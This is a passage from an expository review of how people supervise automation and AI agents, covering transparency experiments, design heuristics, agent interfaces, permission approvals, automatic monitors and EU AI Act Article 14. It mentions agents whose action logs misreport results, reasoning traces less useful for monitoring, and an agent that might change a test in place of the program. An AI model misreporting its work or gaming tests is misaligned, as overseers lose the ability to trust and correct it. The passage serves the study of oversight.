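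An earlier experiment with pilots, by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, found that displaying confidence reduced over-reliance on advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it. A confidence label that helps in one system may therefore not help in another. If even the advice with the lowest rating is probably right, the interface should also make the advice quick to check.

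### What reviews of the evidence found

In a 2022 systematic review in *Human Factors*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir examined 17 controlled experiments on transparency. They found that transparency tended to help overall, with promising results for situation awareness and performance and no added workload. This conclusion covers people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents, but not people who only monitor. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers integrated the extra information into the main display.

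Tatasciore and colleagues cite this review along with a 2020 review by Bhaskara and others and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others. All three support the view that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or raising workload, though results for speed and workload vary between individual studies. Helldin and others, for example, found that showing the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors improved target classification but slowed people down and raised their workload.

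Much of this research used students in simplified tasks, so studies of professionals are especially valuable. Tatasciore and colleagues list several that generally favoured transparency, including Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 study of nuclear plant control and others on ship navigation, soldiers' manoeuvres and the supervision of automated driving. This is encouraging, particularly because Skraaning and Jamieson's earlier simulator studies had failed to support a popular theory about automation. They also stress that what transparent automation should show depends on the kind of work. A reactor operator may want to see which valves a controller is about to move, while a drone operator wants to know why the planner chose one vehicle over another.

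### Why the results differ

The automation's mistakes had different causes in different experiments. Mercado and colleagues gave participants information that their agent lacked, and this caused its mistakes. Once the screen showed what the plan assumed, a participant could compare it with what she knew, as the drone supervisor did with the fog. The Recommender's mistakes were in its calculations, so participants had to compare a graph with a map and check the figures. This difference may explain why transparency helped people reject bad plans with the first kind of mistake but not the second, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

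Showing an operator how the automation works also differs from telling her its reasons. The Recommender's graphs showed its workings, so a missing rain symbol was evidence of an error. RoboLeader's "Dense fog ahead" gives only a conclusion, which can be true even if the recommended detour is worse. To judge the detour, an operator needs to know what RoboLeader checked on that route. A short list of the conditions it checked on each route would show her whether it had checked only one route.

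Examining the automation's reasoning takes longer than reading its conclusion. The Recommender's users had 25 seconds. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation would take 15 of those seconds to read, leaving ten to look at the map and decide. Graphics can reduce the reading, but they put more items on the screen. People who found the transparent display quicker to use may have saved time by accepting its summary instead of checking it. For each factor, the display drew a green border around the vehicle it rated better, which would have made it easy to accept the summary unchecked. The borders appeared even when the rating was wrong.

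A well-worded explanation can also persuade people without informing them. *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust*, an online survey of research on AI agents, cites a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether or not it was correct. Researchers can measure this effect by giving equally clear explanations for right and wrong advice, then comparing how often people accept each kind with and without the explanations. If acceptance rises by the same amount for right and wrong advice, the explanations are persuading people without helping them judge whether the advice is correct.

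People have less incentive to check automation as it improves. If each check takes 20 seconds, an operator who checks everything will spend an average of 80 seconds for each mistake she finds when the automation is wrong once in four times. When it is wrong once in 500 times, she will spend nearly three hours per mistake, and few people would keep that up. For very reliable automation, it may be better to display the assumptions most likely to fail and draw attention to them only when they look doubtful.

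### During the task or afterwards

In *Supporting human-AI teams* (2023), Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency keeps the operator's understanding of the system up to date while she works with it. Explainability concerns the logic and factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a similar definition of transparency from the US National Academies: "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system".

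Suppose drone 2 turns south on its way to the bridge. The supervisor needs to see at once that it has turned, that a new no-fly zone blocks its route, and that it will now arrive at 10:18. This information supports her awareness of the current flight. After the flight, she can learn that the planner keeps drones five kilometres from every no-fly zone, which explains the long detour. Knowing this rule improves her mental model, so next time she can predict the detour before takeoff.

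Even an excellent explanation doesn't help an operator if it arrives too late. KNKT's report on Lion Air Flight 610 explains in detail how MCAS worked, but the crew needed a fraction of that information during the flight. Operators also shouldn't have to absorb too much at the moment of decision. A supervisor who has 25 seconds to choose a vehicle should already know the planner's general rules from training or from reviewing earlier missions, and the screen should show how they apply now.

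The distinction is less clear for the second level of Chen's model. "Drone 1 has no thermal camera" explains a choice the agent has already made, but the supervisor needs to know it before she approves the plan. The designer has to judge whether the information can still change a decision when the operator reads it.

### Guidelines for joint activity

Designers need these findings in a form they can apply. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turned a review of 120 articles into 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for technology that shares a task with people. The last five concern coordination between people and automation:

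| Heuristic | What the display should let users do |
|---|---|
| Global explanations | Understand how the system generally turns data into outputs, and when it is likely to fail |
| Local explanations | See how and why it is making its decisions in the current situation |
| Clear modes | Know the current mode, how it works and what will cause a change |
| Predictable behaviour | Predict the automation's future actions with reasonable accuracy |
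| Anomaly and misalignment | Recognise when the automation's picture of the world is wrong |

Under the heuristic on predictable behaviour, users should be able to anticipate what data the automation will receive, what it will do with that data, and how the automation may be changing over time. The last requirement applies to software that learns or that its maker updates. Such changes can make a supervisor's accurate mental model wrong without any indication on the display.

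The final heuristic is the hardest to satisfy, because automation often cannot detect its own mistakes. Jalaeian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that may register obstacles on a clear road because its sensors are muddy. They recommend showing the automation's interpretation next to other information about the world, so a person can notice any conflict. The designer should also show which data only the automation has, which only people have, and which neither has. On the drone screen, this would reveal that the planner had not received the patrol's radio message.

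Another of the 14 heuristics is that automation should be no more assertive than necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, from presenting data neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting users and taking over from them. A recommendation is moderately assertive, and a misleading one can make people's decisions worse. Showing the weather, cameras and travel times without a recommendation might therefore be safer for a supervisor who has time to compare the drones herself.

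The researchers tested the heuristics in two rounds. Eight practitioners used a preliminary set to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised the set based on their feedback. Another 13 practitioners, with one to 25 years of experience, then each rated two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained each score and commented on the wording. The researchers looked for common themes in these answers and revised the heuristics again.

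These rounds tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the heuristics, but not whether following them produces displays that help people supervise automation better. Jalaeian and colleagues say that evaluation in practice is still necessary. The heuristic on predictability would be a good place to start, because researchers can score operators' predictions against what the automation does. They could have practitioners rate several displays against the heuristic, then freeze a simulation and ask operators using each display what the automation will do next. If operators predict no better with the highly rated displays, either the heuristic or the way practitioners judge it needs more work.

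## Supervising AI agents

Language models can now work as agents that write programs or operate a computer by themselves. The supervisor types a request, such as "add refunds to the billing page". The agent plans the work, edits files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. It may continue for hours while the supervisor does something else, so she later has to judge work she did not watch.

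According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of a study by the AI company Anthropic, the median turn in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways. They set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. Most of this resembles Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks, but review matters more than it does in a cockpit because developers can inspect code before using it.

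### What the interface shows

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, read a log of its actions, look at screenshots or take over the browser. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. Interfaces for coding agents have similar elements, but show changes to files.

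| What the supervisor sees | Knowledge it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Future, in broad steps | How the agent will carry out each step, and what it will do if one fails |
| Action log | Past and present | Whether each action had the effect the log describes |
| File changes | Past, line by line | Whether the new code is right, and which other parts rely on it |
| Approval request | The next action | What will follow from it |
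| Test results | Some contingencies of the program the agent wrote | Every case the tests leave out |

An action log can be wrong in the same way as a "valve open" light that shows only that the valve was commanded to open. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's study was using an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

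Users can learn little from these elements about the agent's own contingencies. The clearest contingencies come from the conventional software around the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automatic check, instead of the user, reviews each action and blocks risky ones. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can learn that rule as easily as a plant operator learns when a drain opens.

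The setting is also a mode, and it can mislead users as cockpit modes can mislead pilots. Many users have written rules that let broad classes of commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to approve every command herself may therefore have less protection than before if she has forgotten an old rule.

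### Why agents are harder to predict than autopilots

Engineers write an autopilot's rules, so even an obscure exception is recorded in a specification or in code. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and nobody can read the result as a list of if-then rules, so people have to infer the rules by watching what the model does.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their agent made different assumptions about where a user lived when it looked up admission prices at two Seattle attractions. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that she lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box to see their price, it consistently assumed that she did not. A supervisor who had learned from the museum that the agent treated her as a resident would have predicted the wrong price at the aquarium. The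 agent seems to have taken whichever option needed less work, but the researchers' evidence for this comes from two websites, and the supervisor had no rule she could look up.

This also limits the tests for hidden states, because those tests need a table of states and responses. Engineers can write that table for the permission system but not for the model.

An agent may also behave differently when given the same request twice, because the software usually selects the model's words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different series of actions. A supervisor therefore can't reliably predict an agent's behaviour from watching a few runs. If an agent wrongly deletes a file in one run out of ten on average, a supervisor who watches ten runs has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing it happen.

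Many agents display written reasoning as they work. This text is itself an output of the model and may not match what drives its actions, even though it resembles the goals and reasons that a transparent interface should show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The finding comes largely from tests that deliberately provoked the problem, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. Still, the company concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning. A supervisor can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then judge the work by the file changes and the results of running the code.

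### Plans and summaries

A plan gives the supervisor a chance to correct mistakes before they happen. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Involving users helped them repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution. But it also took considerable mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

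Involvement did not make users' trust in the results more accurate. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents fail. Plausible plans may still mislead people, though, since a more capable model may also write more convincing ones.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested what people notice while an agent is running. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Participants and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of recipes in five of ten, and the price of an aquarium pass in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated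 it. Three of those six participants noticed this, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

Participants in one study found an agent's logs long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter summaries. Another study with 12 people compared a flowchart of the agent's steps with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65 per cent with the list, though the two formats were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

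The final study combined the list with links to the evidence in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
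| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports accuracy only as percentages, so the counts in the table are derived from its averages. The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two fewer correct answers. The time saving is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes no difference.

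The green ticks beside requirements may have caused the rise in misplaced confidence, because a tick appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it was not. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand, so an interface that generated them automatically could do worse.

### Code that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the provided checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

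One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would see the fault, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The other 43 attempts broke down at different points:

| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks |
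|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| The participant made a general check, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different fault | 5 |
| The participant obtained evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never obtained the evidence that would have exposed the fault. The faulty code was on the screen, but participants had to know what to test, and they could not tell from a pass on the compulsory checks what those checks had left out. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest an interface that lists the requirements no test has covered, but they did not try it.

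Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of success. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This does not show that slowing people down would help, because finding a defect gives a person more to do and may itself explain the extra time.

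A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Some defects were also much harder than others, with success rates ranging from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so a different choice of defects would change the overall rate of 39 per cent.

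Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They did not check more often, but they were better at recognising a defect.

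### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The SEEV model of attention predicts this decline, since each harmless request lowers the expectation that the next one will matter.

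The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own code might do better, but they would have to do several times better to come close to the automatic check, and their performance would probably also decline over a session.

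Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of these rejections are probably changes of mind rather than corrections, but people still seem to engage more with plans. Users see a plan once, when they have information the agent lacks, such as which approach a colleague has already tried. A request to run a single command comes in the middle of other work, and its consequences may depend on files the user has not opened.

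Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to let it act without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and jc-aiwiki gives a figure of over 40 per cent for users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Both differences would make sense if experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, but the figures do not show how much trouble they missed.

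### Few studies test prediction

Most of these studies measure whether people detect or correct mistakes. Few test whether people can predict what an agent will do, though a supervisor needs that ability to prevent mistakes.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), about 80 people read a chatbot's standing instructions and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with the measured values, but people generally overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones, including a tendency to flatter. Because the study measured a chatbot's personality traits inside the model, it doesn't show whether people can predict which files an agent will change.

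*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of commercial agents, also provides indirect evidence. The first barrier it identifies is a mismatch between the agents' behaviour and users' mental models. Many participants thought they had to get their first request exactly right, while some found that an agent could do far more with a brief request than they had expected.

Researchers could adapt SAGAT, in which they freeze a simulation and ask the operator questions about it. They might pause a coding agent and ask its supervisor, "If this test fails, will the agent change the program or the test?" An agent's behaviour varies, so a single outcome would not be a reliable check on the supervisor's answer. But researchers can copy the agent and its files and restart both repeatedly from the same point, which is impossible with a real power station. If the agent changes the test in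 six of 20 restarts, the best estimate of the probability is 30 per cent, and a supervisor who thought it would never happen can correct that expectation.

### One supervisor and many agents

Research on unmanned vehicles offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the main measures in 2003. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to set it going again. Fan-out is the number of vehicles she can keep working. A common formula is:

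fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If an agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can handle 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents, because she can attend to the other four while the first one works.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that vehicles also wait for the supervisor's attention, either in a queue or because she has not noticed that they need it. They added this waiting time to the interaction time. With an average wait of five minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3. In their simulation of unmanned aircraft, waiting reduced the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 per cent, and loss of situation awareness was the main cause.

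The formula suggests that one person can supervise more agents if each agent can work for longer, but that depends on how long the review takes. If 80 minutes of work takes 20 minutes to review, the fan-out is still 5. Neglect time is also hard to measure when an agent can make a silent mistake. An operator can see on the map that a stopped drone needs attention, whereas an agent that ignores refunds keeps working and reports success.

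AI companies already run far more agents than people could supervise in this way. Mint's news report *AI's role in building AI surging* says that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its busiest internal platform in August 2026, based on figures the company published in September. If each person supervised five agents, Anthropic would need 6,000 supervisors working at any given time, day or night.

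Anthropic uses automatic monitors to supervise AI agents. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

People who review only the 50 cases that monitors flag from 100,000 agent transcripts are supervising the monitors more than the agents. To predict what will reach them, they need to know which behaviour the monitors flag and which they miss. The flagged cases can't show what the monitors miss, but reviewing a random sample of the rest would help. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no problems, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts contained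 one, provided that they would recognise a problem when they saw it. That could still leave almost 1,000 transcripts with problems that the monitors missed.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". In proportion to the risk, the person responsible must be able to:

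- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirements that an operator can reverse the system's actions and stop it are hard to meet for an agent that acts on a computer. Nobody can restore a deleted database unless the designer has arranged a backup. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. To halt safely, it may have to finish the current record or undo the whole transfer.

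Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a general coding agent would not.

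The Article sets no minimum for how many anomalies a supervisor must detect. An interface with a clear description of the system, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button would address much of the Article's list. Its users might still miss most faults, as Anthropic's testers did. A provider could test whether oversight is effective by planting faults before release and counting how many the intended supervisors catch, including late in a long session.
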